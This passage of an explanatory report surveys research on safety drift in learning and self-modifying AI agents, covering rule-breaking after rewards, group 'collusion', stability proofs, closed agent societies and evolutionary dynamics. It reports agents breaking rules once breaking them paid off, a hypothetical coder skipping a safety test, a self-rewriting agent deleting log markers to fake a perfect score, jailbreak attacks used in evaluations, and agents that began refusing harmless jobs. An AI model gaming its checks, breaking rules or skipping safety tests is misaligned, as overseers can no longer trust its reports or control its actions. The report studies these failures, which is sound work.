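Violations increased in every version, and most of the trained models lost much of the improvement from training. In the sixth round, however, each trained model still broke fewer rules than its untrained counterpart. Llama trained with GRPO broke rules on 13 of the 64 prompts, compared with 47 for untrained Llama. The increases were mostly gradual, apart from a jump after the first round in some versions, although the word "tipping" suggests a sudden switch.

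Han and colleagues designed the rewards to favour breaking the rule, which they describe as a lapse in supervision, and chose scenarios in which breaking it hurt nobody. The experiment therefore shows that these models give up an arbitrary rule when they can see from their own record that following it costs them money, as many people would. It doesn't show whether they would give up a rule against harming someone as readily. Claude's answer to the gunshot patient suggests that the stakes can matter.

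In a second experiment, agents solved easy mathematics problems before hard ones and could pay extra to use a calculation tool. Qwen with GRPO solved 83% of the hard problems after one easy problem, but 54% after four. Han and colleagues attribute this drop partly to the agents abandoning the tool. But the agents had used it on only 8% of problems to begin with, so its loss could explain at most 8 of the 29 percentage points. The rest must have another cause, perhaps that the easy problems encouraged careless reasoning.

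### One violation or ten

In Han and colleagues' multi-agent experiment, eight copies of Qwen3-8B played a game for three rounds. Each agent decided whether to join a joint action that the extra training had taught it to avoid. If enough agents joined, every agent's capital grew by 20%, even if it had stayed out. If too few joined, the agents that joined lost 20%. After each round, every agent saw what the others had done.

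When success required four agents, 76.8% of untrained agents joined at first (43 of 56), compared with 57.1% after DPO (32 of 56) and 35.7% after GRPO (20 of 56). Each total of 56 covers eight agents in seven versions of the game. The rates rose in later rounds. In one group trained with GRPO, five agents joined in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success required six or eight agents, early attempts usually failed and joining became rarer, often falling almost to zero.

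After a successful first round, agents' chance of joining the second was usually above 75%, and it was 100% for the GRPO-trained agents in the four-agent game. That 100% comes from at most five successful games, because there were only 20 joiners and each successful group had four. In a later version of the paper, the researchers also varied the rewards and found that they mattered less than how many agents had to join and whether earlier attempts had worked.

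Han and colleagues call joining "collusion", but in one version of the game it means investing in a shared pool that benefits everyone. The agents did nothing wrong there except ignore their training. The experiment still shows that, at least in a small model, a visible success can overturn a trained preference in a whole group within two rounds.

The outcome can depend on a tiny difference, as an invented example shows. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example in 1978 to explain riots. Suppose the company runs ten coders that share a log of finished jobs, and one of them finds a way to skip a slow safety test. Each coder has a threshold, the number of other coders it must see skip the test successfully before it does the same.

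| Team | The ten coders' thresholds | Coders that end up skipping the test |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| South | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |

In both teams, the coder with a threshold of 0 skips the test without seeing anyone else do it. In the North team, the coder with a threshold of 1 skips it after seeing that one success, the next coder skips it after seeing two, and so on until all ten skip the test. In the South team, nobody else will act on a single example, so the violation never spreads.

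The average threshold is 4.5 in one team and 4.6 in the other. If the company tests each coder alone with an empty log, it will find one offender in each team and conclude that the teams are equally safe. To tell the teams apart, it would have to show the coders logs with one, two or more successful violations and count how many coders follow. The company could also let each coder read the records of only two colleagues. Coders with thresholds of 3 or more would then never see enough examples, and at most three coders in the North team would skip the test.

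Real agents would not have fixed thresholds, and copies of one model would probably have similar ones. Similar thresholds make the outcome more extreme. A single accident spreads to the whole team in the next round if all ten coders need one example, but has no effect if they all need two.

### Does the problem need a group?

Most of the changes described here would happen to an agent working alone. The retrained models, the bug-fixing agent, Zhao and colleagues' web agents and the baker were all single agents. A monolithic assistant that learns from its own work could drift in the same way, and it would have all the company's passwords. These studies are a reason not to let agents change themselves unchecked, but they provide little evidence about whether several agents are worse than one.

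A group does add a way for one agent's discovery to reach the others. Suppose each of ten agents has a 5% chance in a given month of stumbling on a violation that pays. If they keep separate memories, on average half an agent changes. If they share one memory and all copy what they find there, the chance that at least one of them makes the discovery is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40,$$

and all ten then change together, which gives an average of four. But the sharing causes this increase, and a designer can have ten agents without it.

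### Learning that leaves safety intact

Not every agent that learned became less safe. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving skills, which are reusable procedures drawn from past tasks. All 21 wrote some unsafe skills, but in six the harm did not carry over into a new session. In SEABench, only the unchanging assistant failed on 242 test versions, while only the changing one failed on 514. Agents can also learn caution from experience, as they did in Han and colleagues' game when early attempts to join failed.

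Mao and colleagues also tested the most successful remedy in these studies. Their system checks each skill when the agent saves it and again when the agent retrieves it for a later task. Harm in new sessions fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, while the agents' performance on harmless work during learning changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points. Shao and colleagues proposed a similar check but did not test it.

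Zhao and colleagues stored examples of refusals alongside the agents' other memories. This largely stopped the rise in harmful behaviour, but the agents also began to refuse harmless jobs. A company might accept that in an agent that handles payments, but not in one that answers routine questions.

### Which limits would have prevented the changes?

Freezing the weights would have prevented only the harm from retraining. The web agents, the personal assistants and the baker all changed their behaviour while their weights were frozen.

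Wiping the memory after every job would have kept Han and colleagues' agents behaving as they did in the first round, so Llama with GRPO would have broken the rule 7.8% of the time instead of 20.3%. It would also have kept the eight players from learning that joining had worked. But wiping the memory also erases anything useful the agent has learned. Shao and colleagues' bug-fixing agent solved 46% of its sample of bugs without its memory and 60% with it, and a company may not want to give up that improvement.

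A fixed list of tools and a fixed workflow would have blocked the other two pathways. If the company allows changes, it needs a rule for accepting them, and an obvious one is to accept whatever raises the score. *Masked Erosion* (2026) examines how such rules lose safeguards that the score barely measures. Suppose an agent's instructions forbid it to reveal passwords, but the current model would refuse anyway. Deleting the instruction then has no effect on the test results. It matters only when the company later switches to a model that needs the instruction. One rule that the paper considers restores the previous wording of the safety text after every change but lets the agent revise everything else.

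The strict build described at the start of the report would rule out all four pathways, because it has empty memories, no shared drive and a specification that only a named engineer can change. None of these experiments tested such a system, so they are evidence about looser ones. A separate question is whether a group that keeps adapting could be mathematically guaranteed to stay stable.

Most of these tests measured an agent's willingness to do harm, but the harm it can do also depends on its permissions. Experience evidently weakens an agent's refusals, whereas a £50 refund cap enforced by ordinary software stays in place even if the agent learns that refunds earn good ratings. The cap only works if the agent can't change it, and an agent that can rewrite its own tools and settings may be able to.

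## Can a group that keeps adapting be proved stable?

A safety test goes out of date as agents learn, but a mathematical proof could in principle cover every later state. Some researchers have published proofs that an adapting system will stay within bounds, while others have published a proof that a closed society of agents cannot stay safe. These results conflict less than they seem to, because their assumptions and definitions of "stable" differ.

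### Two stable rules that fail together

Suppose the company's planner and reader each keep notes that contain some error. When the planner updates, both errors halve as old notes expire, but the planner also overreacts to the reader's notes and adds twice the reader's error to its own. When the reader updates, it overreacts to the planner's notes in the same way. With the planner's error written first, the two updates are

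$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{(planner)}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{(reader)}.$$

If only the planner updates, every error eventually disappears. The reader's error halves each time because nothing adds to it, and once it is negligible, the planner's error halves each time too. The same happens with the roles reversed if only the reader updates, so each rule is stable on its own.

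Now let them take turns, starting with an error of 1 in the planner's notes and none in the reader's.

| Turn | Who updates | Planner's error | Reader's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Reader | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | Planner | 4.25 | 1 |
| 3 | Reader | 2.1 | 9 |
| 4 | Planner | 19.1 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Reader | 9.5 | 40.4 |
| 6 | Planner | 85.5 | 20.2 |

The errors grow about 4.5-fold every two turns, because each agent picks up the other's error just after it has grown and before it can fade. After ten turns the planner's error is about 1,700. Ten updates by the reader alone would have left no error larger than 0.04.

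The pair becomes stable if the agents alternate slowly enough. If each agent updates five times in a row before the other starts, the errors shrink by about 60% every ten turns. With four updates in a row, they still grow by slightly less than 1% every eight turns. Because stability depends on how often the agents alternate, testing each agent separately cannot show whether the pair is stable.

### Five levels of agency

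Control theory, the engineering study of how to keep machines in a desired state, has long examined systems that switch between rules. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) apply it to AI agents that help run equipment such as vehicles and factory machinery. They define agency by what an agent may change while running. A system that follows fixed rules without human help is autonomous but has no agency in this sense.

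Their framework has five levels, and each includes the powers of the levels below it. The examples here come from the invented company.

| Level | What the agent may change while running | Example | Effect on stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The reader fills in the same form in the same way every time | Engineers can analyse one unchanging system |
| 2 | Its parameters and memory | The reader learns from past contracts | The system changes over time, and stays stable if it changes slowly enough |
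| 3 | Which of several given tools or strategies it uses | The planner switches between quick and careful checking | Strategies that are stable alone can become unstable if the agent switches too often |
| 4 | How tools and steps are connected | The planner adds a second reader | New parts bring their own memory and delays, so changes of structure need limits too |
| 5 | Its goals and overall design | The planner decides that speed matters more than accuracy | The meaning of a good result changes, so designers have to limit which goals it may adopt and how fast |

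The company's strict build is close to level 1, while the looser build, whose agents rewrite their own procedures, has reached level 4.

### One budget for every kind of change

Eslami and Yu's first theorem concerns an agent that learns and switches strategies at the same time. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a single number that measures how far a system is from its desired state. While the agent keeps one strategy and learns nothing, this number shrinks at a rate $\gamma$. Learning slows the shrinkage by some amount $a$, and each switch can multiply the number by up to $\nu$. The system is certain to settle if $\gamma$ is larger than $a$ and the average time $\tau$ between switches satisfies

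$$\tau > \frac{\ln \nu}{\gamma - a}.$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 per hour and a switch can double the distance from the desired state. Without learning, the agent may switch every 1.4 hours on average. If learning subtracts 0.3 per hour from $\gamma$, the agent has to wait an average of 3.5 hours between switches. If learning subtracts 0.5 or more, the theorem gives no guarantee at any switching rate. An agent that always picks whatever looks best at the moment can easily violate this condition.

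Delays reduce the margin too, and so do changes to the workflow or the goals. Eslami and Yu combine them all in what they call a stability budget:

$$\gamma > \text{learning} + \text{redesign} + \text{delay} + \text{switching} + \text{reconnection}.$$

The budget matters for groups because different agents may control different terms. Suppose $\gamma$ is 10, and one agent learns, a second switches tools and a third waits for slow searches. If each uses 4 units of the budget, any two fit within it but all three exceed it, and no agent can tell this from its own behaviour. Eslami and Yu conclude that such agents need a shared budget or a supervisor, but they analyse only a single agent in detail and leave the theory of groups to later work.

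The condition is also only a sufficient one. A system that exceeds the budget has lost its guarantee, but it may still be stable.

Eslami and Yu suggest treating a language model agent's decisions as proposals that ordinary software may reject, for instance when a switch comes too soon after the last one. Designers can also leave a gap between the thresholds for switching in each direction, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Both measures would fit well in the interfaces of a bounded system.

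Eslami and Yu's simulations are weaker than their theorems. In one, a small language model chose the threshold for switching between two controllers that were each stable alone, and they report that rapid switching made the machine unstable. But no pattern of switching between the controllers printed in the paper can cause instability, because the quantity $(x_1 - x_2)^2 + x_2^2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the machine's two state variables, always shrinks under both. The simulation may have included something that the paper omits. In a second simulation, the machine's errors grew much more when it stayed longer in one of two arrangements. Slow switching helps only if each arrangement is stable on its own.

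### A drone swarm that learns within limits

Bychkov (2026), in *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms*, tries to guarantee stability for a real group, a drone swarm that learns in three ways at once. Every 20 milliseconds, each drone adjusts its own controller by strengthening connections between units that are active together. Every two seconds, a coordinating policy learns from rewards how to direct the drones. Every 20 seconds, a third process adjusts the drones' learning rules. The coordinating policy therefore has to direct drones whose behaviour keeps changing, partly in response to its own signals.

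Bychkov proves a bound on the swarm's error, meaning how far its performance falls short of the best possible, under five conditions:

1. A steady pull towards zero keeps each drone's weights from growing, and the drone learns slowly enough for the pull to work.
2. The three kinds of learning run at clearly different speeds.
3. One update to a drone changes the coordinator's decisions only slightly.
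4. The slowest process takes small steps.
5. A set of engineering "contracts" holds at the start. One caps how far a drone's weights can move in a single update, and another freezes the weights that control its response to danger.

The way these limits combine is easiest to see in the coordinator's internal picture of each drone. Between two of the coordinator's updates, a drone updates itself 100 times, and each update moves its weights by at most 0.0001. If the picture can change five times as much as the weights do, it drifts by at most

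$$5 \times 100 \times 0.0001 = 0.05.$$

Bychkov then removes one limit at a time.

| What fails | What follows in Bychkov's calculation |
|---|---|
| The pull towards zero | The weights grow steadily, to 3.5 after 100 seconds and 350 after 10,000 seconds, instead of staying below 71 |
| The cap on each update | The drift rises from 0.05 to 1.05, and the error bound for 30 drones from 75 to about 1,577 |
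| The separation of speeds (the coordinator updates every 20 seconds instead of every two) | The drift rises to 0.5, and the error bound grows about tenfold |

Only the first failure produces unlimited growth. After about 34 minutes the weights would pass 71, and the proof assumes the coordinator's picture is accurate only below that size. In the other two cases the error still has a limit, but the limit is useless because the best score 30 drones could achieve is only about 300 on the same scale.

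Even with every condition met, the guarantee is loose, since ten drones could still lose up to 47 points out of roughly 100. The numbers come from putting typical values into formulas, not from flying or simulating a swarm. The guarantee also depends on the assumption that calculations for a fixed environment give an upper limit on the loss in a changing one.

The safety guarantee is much simpler and firmer. As long as a drone's response to danger depends only on the frozen weights, nothing it learns elsewhere can change that response, however badly the other bounds fail.

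The third kind of learning could in principle break the contracts, so Bychkov allows a change only if it is smaller than the distance to the nearest violation. That distance has to be measured again before each change. If a system starts 1 unit from a violation and takes steps of 0.3, the rule guarantees three steps but not a fourth.

### From drones to language models

Bychkov's proof assumes that small changes to the weights cause small changes in behaviour. This assumption does not hold for language-model agents, because a single note, such as "the manager no longer needs to approve refunds", can reverse what an agent does. Nobody knows which of a language model's weights to freeze to keep it safe. Freezing all of them is not enough, because agents with frozen weights have become less safe as their memories grew. The closest equivalent to the drone's frozen weights is a rule in ordinary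 software, such as the £50 refund cap.

Other researchers avoid the problem by treating the language model as a source of limited disturbance. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of such designs, explains that if a control loop is stable and the model's errors never exceed a certain size, the loop's final error stays in proportion to that size. This result is useful if the model only suggests settings for a machine and software limits them. It is harder to apply to a group that writes contracts, because there is no obvious way to measure the size of an error.

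For a system made of several language-model agents, *AOI* (2025) derives a bound from a similar assumption. If each step multiplies the existing error $e_t$ by at most $\alpha$, which is less than 1, and adds at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$e_{t+1} \le \alpha e_t + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{so in the long run} \quad e_t \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\alpha}.$$

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that old errors fade, which is the main thing a company would want to know.

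Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a tested result in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*. Their agents each hold a numerical estimate and revise it after reading the others' messages. A simple model predicts each revised estimate as a weighted average, with weight $\lambda$ on the other agents' estimates and $1-\lambda$ on the agent's own original one. If no agent departs from this rule by more than $\delta$ in a round, the group's estimates stay within $\delta/(1-\lambda_{\max})$ of the model's prediction, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest $\lambda$ in the group. When the researchers told agents to stay anchored to their original estimates, the median $\lambda$ was 0.25. If every agent had that value, the bound would be about $1.3\delta$. For $\lambda = 1$, where agents ignore their original estimates, the researchers constructed a case in which the gap between the group and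 the prediction grows every round.

Anchoring does for these agents roughly what the pull towards zero does for the drones. But a group can stay close to the prediction and still be wrong. When agents pay attention only to the most prominent source, the same theory predicts that a few members will determine the result, however large the group is.

### The case against a closed society

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, a paper named after a social network where AI agents post and reply. They claim that no society of agents can evolve continuously, be completely isolated from outside correction and remain safe, all at the same time.

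The human standard of safety is written $\pi^*$, which gives the probability that an ideally safe system would produce each possible text. The state of all the agents in round $t$ is $\Theta_t$. The society is isolated if, given its current state, knowing $\pi^*$ would not help predict its next state. In practice, this means that the agents train on their own output and nobody checks it against human standards.

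The proof then uses mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is zero if they are independent. Suppose the company is equally likely to allow or forbid refunds. A memo that always records the policy correctly contains one bit of information about it. If the memo is wrong 11% of the time, it contains about half a bit.

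For an isolated society, Wang and colleagues show that

$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t).$$

They obtain this from a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, which takes only a few lines to prove. We can count the information that two successive states jointly contain about $\pi^*$ in either order:

$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_t) + I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1}\mid\Theta_t) = I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1}) + I(\pi^*;\Theta_t\mid\Theta_{t+1}).$$

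The second term on the left is the information the new state adds for someone who already knows the old one, and isolation makes it zero. The last term on the right is the information the old state still adds for someone who knows the new one, and this can't be negative. Removing both terms leaves the inequality, which means the new state can't restore information that the old one had lost.

The argument has a technical gap. Wang and colleagues describe $\pi^*$ as a fixed standard, but nothing can provide information about a quantity with only one possible value. If we take their description literally, both sides of the inequality are zero. The result becomes meaningful if we suppose that people might have held any of several standards, and ask how well the agents' state identifies the actual one.

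### Does safety have to decline?

The inequality shows that information about safety cannot increase in an isolated society, but not that it must decrease. Suppose ordinary software enforces the company's rules from a file that the agents cannot edit, and the agents change only their sales techniques. They could evolve for years without outside correction, lose none of the information in the file, and remain safe in every respect that the rules cover. The claim that evolution, isolation and lasting safety can never coexist is therefore too strong.

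Wang and colleagues give a second argument for an actual decline. When agents train on a limited sample of their own output, the sample may leave out safe behaviour that is rare, and the training then does nothing to preserve that behaviour. If the behaviour appears once in every 1,000 outputs and the agents train on 500, the sample will miss it 61% of the time.

This is a plausible way for a group to lose a safeguard it rarely needs. But the theorem assumes the crucial step, that behaviour becomes less likely on average when nothing similar appears in the sample. It also applies only once some safe behaviour has become rare, and the conclusion is that isolated evolution "typically" degrades safety. Sampling can also eliminate rare harmful behaviour, so it doesn't by itself push a society towards harm.

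Another difficulty is that information about safety is not the same as safe behaviour. A group that knows every rule and deliberately does the opposite reveals the rules perfectly through its behaviour, while a group that forgets them all and refuses every request reveals nothing about them but does little harm. An isolated group could also become safer by practising rules it already knows but often breaks.

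Wang and colleagues also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the agents' outputs are from $\pi^*$. This is closer to measuring behaviour, but the inequality doesn't limit the divergence. The measure also counts a loss of variety as a loss of safety, so a group that gave the same harmless answer to everything would score badly.

The paper compares the loss of safety to the growth of disorder in a closed physical system. This comparison does not supply the missing step in the argument, because the second law of thermodynamics does not determine whether a computer keeps an accurate copy of a rule.

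### Twenty rounds in a small society

Wang and colleagues also tested two small systems built on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds each. In the first, one agent wrote questions and another answered them, and the researchers retrained both agents on the results. In the second, an agent discussed a topic with all the others in each round, and the group stored a summary in memory.

After each round, the researchers put 50 harmful requests to the agents, using an attack that adds text designed to overcome a model's refusals. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge whether the attacks succeeded, and a separate scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful) to measure how harmful the answers were. They also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

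In the retrained pair, attacks succeeded more often as the rounds went on, the average harmfulness score rose from 3.6 to 4.1, and accuracy on TruthfulQA fell. The system with shared memory lost its resistance to attacks more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster. Wang and colleagues suggest that the summaries spread and reinforced factual mistakes.

These results fit the predicted decline and the safety losses in single agents that change themselves. But the agents' answers were already quite harmful under attack at the start, with a score of 3.6 out of 5. The experiment used one small model and had no matching group that received outside correction, so it can't show that isolation caused the decline. Its 20 rounds also can't establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that safety is "always vanishing". The paper's examples from Moltbook are individual conversations, so they can't measure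 a trend either.

### What changes when something outside corrects the group

Once people review the agents' work and the agents learn from the reviews, the society is no longer isolated and the inequality doesn't apply. Reviewers can restore a forgotten rule or tell the agents that the rules have changed.

The predicted decline also doesn't apply to a fixed rule that nobody updates, like those in the company's uneditable file, whether we count the rule as part of the society or as outside it. But the rule can't supply anything its designers didn't think of, as a human reviewer can.

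Wang and colleagues propose external filters, periodic comparison with an earlier version, fresh outside data and the deletion of old memories, but they tested none of these. How well correction works will depend on its speed. Suppose drift adds two percentage points a week to the share of jobs on which agents break a rule, and a weekly review removes a fifth of the violations that have built up. By the formula in *AOI*, the share settles at $2/(1-0.8) = 10\%$. If the review removes half of them instead, the share settles at 4%, and without reviews it keeps rising.

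Companies will want to automate some of this correction with a gate that accepts or rejects each change the agents propose. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic gate can always reach a decision while also accepting every improvement and rejecting everything else. They construct a program that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Adding randomness to the gate does not help.

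A company can still have a safe gate if it is willing to reject some good changes. But most gates rely on tests of limited length, and Moser and colleagues show that even perfectly enforcing a test score may not be enough. They construct a series of changes in which every step raises the test score and lowers true performance.

Small risks also add up. If each accepted change has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe change among 1,000 is about 63%. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) therefore requires the sum of the risks to stay finite however long a system runs, and the expected number of accepted improvements to grow without limit. A gate that accepts only changes proved safe adds no risk, but the system can keep improving only if the gate keeps finding proofs.

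Such proofs are feasible for narrow properties. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes software for running agents, with an automated check that nothing can bypass the controls on their actions. The check covers every possible case, but only in a simplified model of the software. The developers report that these core protections held through six further releases, including ones that extended the checks to memory and self-improvement.

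The impossibility argument rules out a closed society learning anything new about what people want, or recovering such knowledge once it has lost it completely. It does not rule out closed groups that preserve a fixed set of rules, or open groups that people correct quickly enough. The company could prove that a refund cap will always hold if its agents cannot alter it, but it has no comparable way to prove that agents that keep learning will continue to treat customers fairly.

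## Can AI agents mutate and evolve?

Natural selection does not require living things. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: members of a population differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents (heredity), and some variants leave more offspring than others because of their differences (differing reproductive success). When all three hold, the variants that leave more offspring become more common, even if nobody wants them to.

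Agents begin to evolve when later agents inherit their changes and some versions leave more copies than others, so an agent that changes only itself is not evolving, however much it changes.

### What later agents could inherit

Agents have several kinds of material that can pass from one to the next, and each can vary and spread in its own way.

| What later agents inherit | How variants arise | Why one variant might spread |
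|---|---|---|
| Prompt (the written instructions) | A person or a language model rewrites it | A company reuses the instructions of its most profitable agent |
| Code (tools and workflow) | An agent edits its own program | Developers download the version with the best test score |
| Memory files | Agents add notes from past jobs | New agents start with the notes of the agent that customers rate highest |
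| Weights | Someone trains a model further or merges two models | Users prefer one modified model to the others |

The company's planner, reader, coder and checker differ, but they are not an evolving population. They do different jobs, so nobody would replace a reader with a copy of the coder. A group of ten coders with slightly different instructions would meet all three conditions if the company replaced the least productive one each week with an altered copy of the best.

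Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking a deployed system for five properties: variation, inheritance, selection pressure, the ability to start new agents without a person, and access to the outside world through browsers, cloud servers or robots. Lewontin's conditions can hold without the last two, as they do among the ten coders. But a system that has those two as well might keep evolving after people stop taking part.

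### How quickly a small advantage spreads

Suppose a variant makes up 1 in 10,000 of a population and leaves 10% more copies per generation than the rest. Let $r$ be the number of agents with the variant divided by the number without it. Each generation multiplies $r$ by 1.1, so after $t$ generations

$$r_t = \frac{1.1^t}{9{,}999}.$$

The variant makes up half the population when $r_t = 1$, which takes

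$$t = \frac{\ln 9{,}999}{\ln 1.1} \approx 97 \text{ generations.}$$

With an advantage of only 1%, it takes about 926 generations.

How long 97 generations take depends on what counts as a generation. They take about three months if the company replaces its agents every day, and about 24 years if each generation is a new version that comes out every three months.

The variant also stays rare for most of that time. After 48 generations, about halfway, it makes up only 1% of the population. A company that tracked its agents' average behaviour would notice almost nothing until quite late.

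The calculation assumes that the variant survives its first few generations, but often it won't. If it starts as a single agent, and each agent of that variant leaves a random number of copies (Poisson-distributed with a mean of 1.1), the variant dies out about 82% of the time.

### Why inaccurate copying stops improvement

Selection can build on an advantage only if the copies keep it. Let $s$ be the variant's advantage and $u$ the fraction of its copies that lose the useful feature. While the variant is rare, each generation multiplies its numbers, relative to the rest, by

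$$(1+s)(1-u).$$

For an advantage of 10%, this is greater than 1 only if fewer than about 9.1% of copies lose the feature. For an advantage of 1%, the limit is just under 1%. Even below the limit, the variant never takes over completely, because its own faulty copies keep joining the rest of the population. Its share settles at

$$1 - \frac{u(1+s)}{s}.$$

With an advantage of 10%, that is 89% of the population if 1% of copies lose the feature, but only 45% if 5% do.

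The limit becomes harder to meet as improvements accumulate. Suppose the 10% advantage depends on several instructions working together, and each instruction has a 1% chance of being spoiled each time the set is copied. A set of nine instructions can only just spread, while a set of ten loses good copies faster than selection replaces them. The chemist Manfred Eigen described a limit of this kind in 1971 for the molecules from which life might have begun.

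Living cells avoid the problem by copying DNA very accurately. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich cite an error rate of at most about one per ten billion base pairs per generation, thanks to proofreading and repair. They also note that the source of mutations in AI is unclear. A computer copies files almost perfectly, so improvements are preserved but no new variants appear. When a language model rewrites a prompt, it can alter every sentence, and although this creates plenty of variants, it may spoil what worked. Agents would evolve complex abilities most easily if they copied most of their material exactly and changed a little at a time, as they can with code.

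### Blind mutation, inherited learning and directed search

Mutations in living things are blind: they occur regardless of whether they would help. A typing error in a prompt is also blind. But a coder agent that reads a failure report and rewrites its own instructions is making a directed change, and a new reader agent that receives an older reader's notes inherits something the older one learned. Neither process has a close parallel in ordinary genetic evolution.

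*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the speeds of these processes in a mathematical model. Each individual chooses between two actions, and random conditions determine which one succeeds in that generation. A lineage grows fastest if the share of its members choosing each action matches how often that action succeeds. In the paper's numerical example, one action's success rate suddenly rises from 40% to 60%, and only 1 in 10,000 individuals already behaves in the way that suits the new conditions.

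Under what the paper calls Darwinian evolution, individuals don't change, but the few well-adapted ones leave more descendants. Lamarckian evolution adds learning that offspring inherit. In the example, this learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap between actual and best behaviour in each generation. Agent-directed evolution adds a search in which each generation tries one or more variants of itself, an evaluator picks the best, and that variant then learns as before. A single variant can close up to half of the gap.

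| Process | Generations needed to remove 99% of the growth lost through poor adaptation |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant at a time | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants at a time | 3.9 |

The Darwinian process is slow mainly because the right behaviour starts out so rare. In this example the well-adapted line has an average advantage of about 8% per generation, so by the earlier arithmetic it needs about 114 generations to reach half the population. Lo and Zhao call this delay the "seed penalty". Learning avoids it because the other 9,999 individuals also improve, rather than waiting to be replaced. The model leaves out mutation, so if nobody started with the right behaviour, its Darwinian population could never acquire it.

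These figures come from assumptions, not measurements of real agents. One optimistic assumption is that learning and search always move behaviour in the right direction. Lo and Zhao also examine what happens when the evaluator has the wrong target. Search then leads the agents to the wrong behaviour, and trying more variants gets them there sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving.

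In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the mistake, because the few that behave correctly are still more successful in reality, but this can take very long. Suppose the best behaviour is to choose the action 60% of the time, but the evaluator rewards choosing it 55% of the time. The well-adapted line then has an advantage of only about 0.5% per generation. Starting from 1 in 10,000, it would need roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population.

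### A program that rewrites itself

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that searches in this directed way. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for an AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the system tests each change instead.

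The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each round, a selection program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance of being picked. The parent studies the records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, which produces a new agent. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

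Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, made the changes in both experiments. The 80 rounds produced 80 agents, many of which shared ancestors, so the longest line of descent was probably much shorter than 80 generations.

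Zhang and colleagues also tested two simpler versions. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements in the offspring never helped to produce further improvements. In the other, each new agent built only on the latest version. Both did worse than the full system, which suggests that inheriting better editing skills and keeping old variants that looked unpromising at first both help.

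The researchers chose both benchmarks, and the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. The experiment is therefore breeding in the sense that people decided what counts as success, although no one inspected each agent before it produced offspring.

Setting the criteria did not guarantee that the agents met them as intended. Lo and Zhao describe a test that used markers in an agent's log to detect "hallucinated" tool use, in which the agent claims to have run a tool when it hasn't. One descendant removed the markers and got a perfect score without fixing the problem, which is an example of the wrong-target result. A fairly simple remedy is to keep the log where the agent can't edit it.

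*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, *Hyperagents* and *Gödel Agent*, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This doesn't necessarily give them control over selection, because an agent that can rewrite its own methods may still have to pass tests that people chose.

### Evolution in a simulated market

The coding agents could read their own test results and try to do better. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) ruled this out by using agents that received no feedback, had no memory and never learned how the market paid them.

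Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, that differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. If its balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the language model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

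The researchers compared three conditions. One market fined an agent 500 units for each wrong answer. Another had no fine for wrong answers but charged one unit for each token, the small piece of text that a model writes at each step. The neutral condition had no money, and the program replaced two randomly chosen agents per round with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times.

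| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

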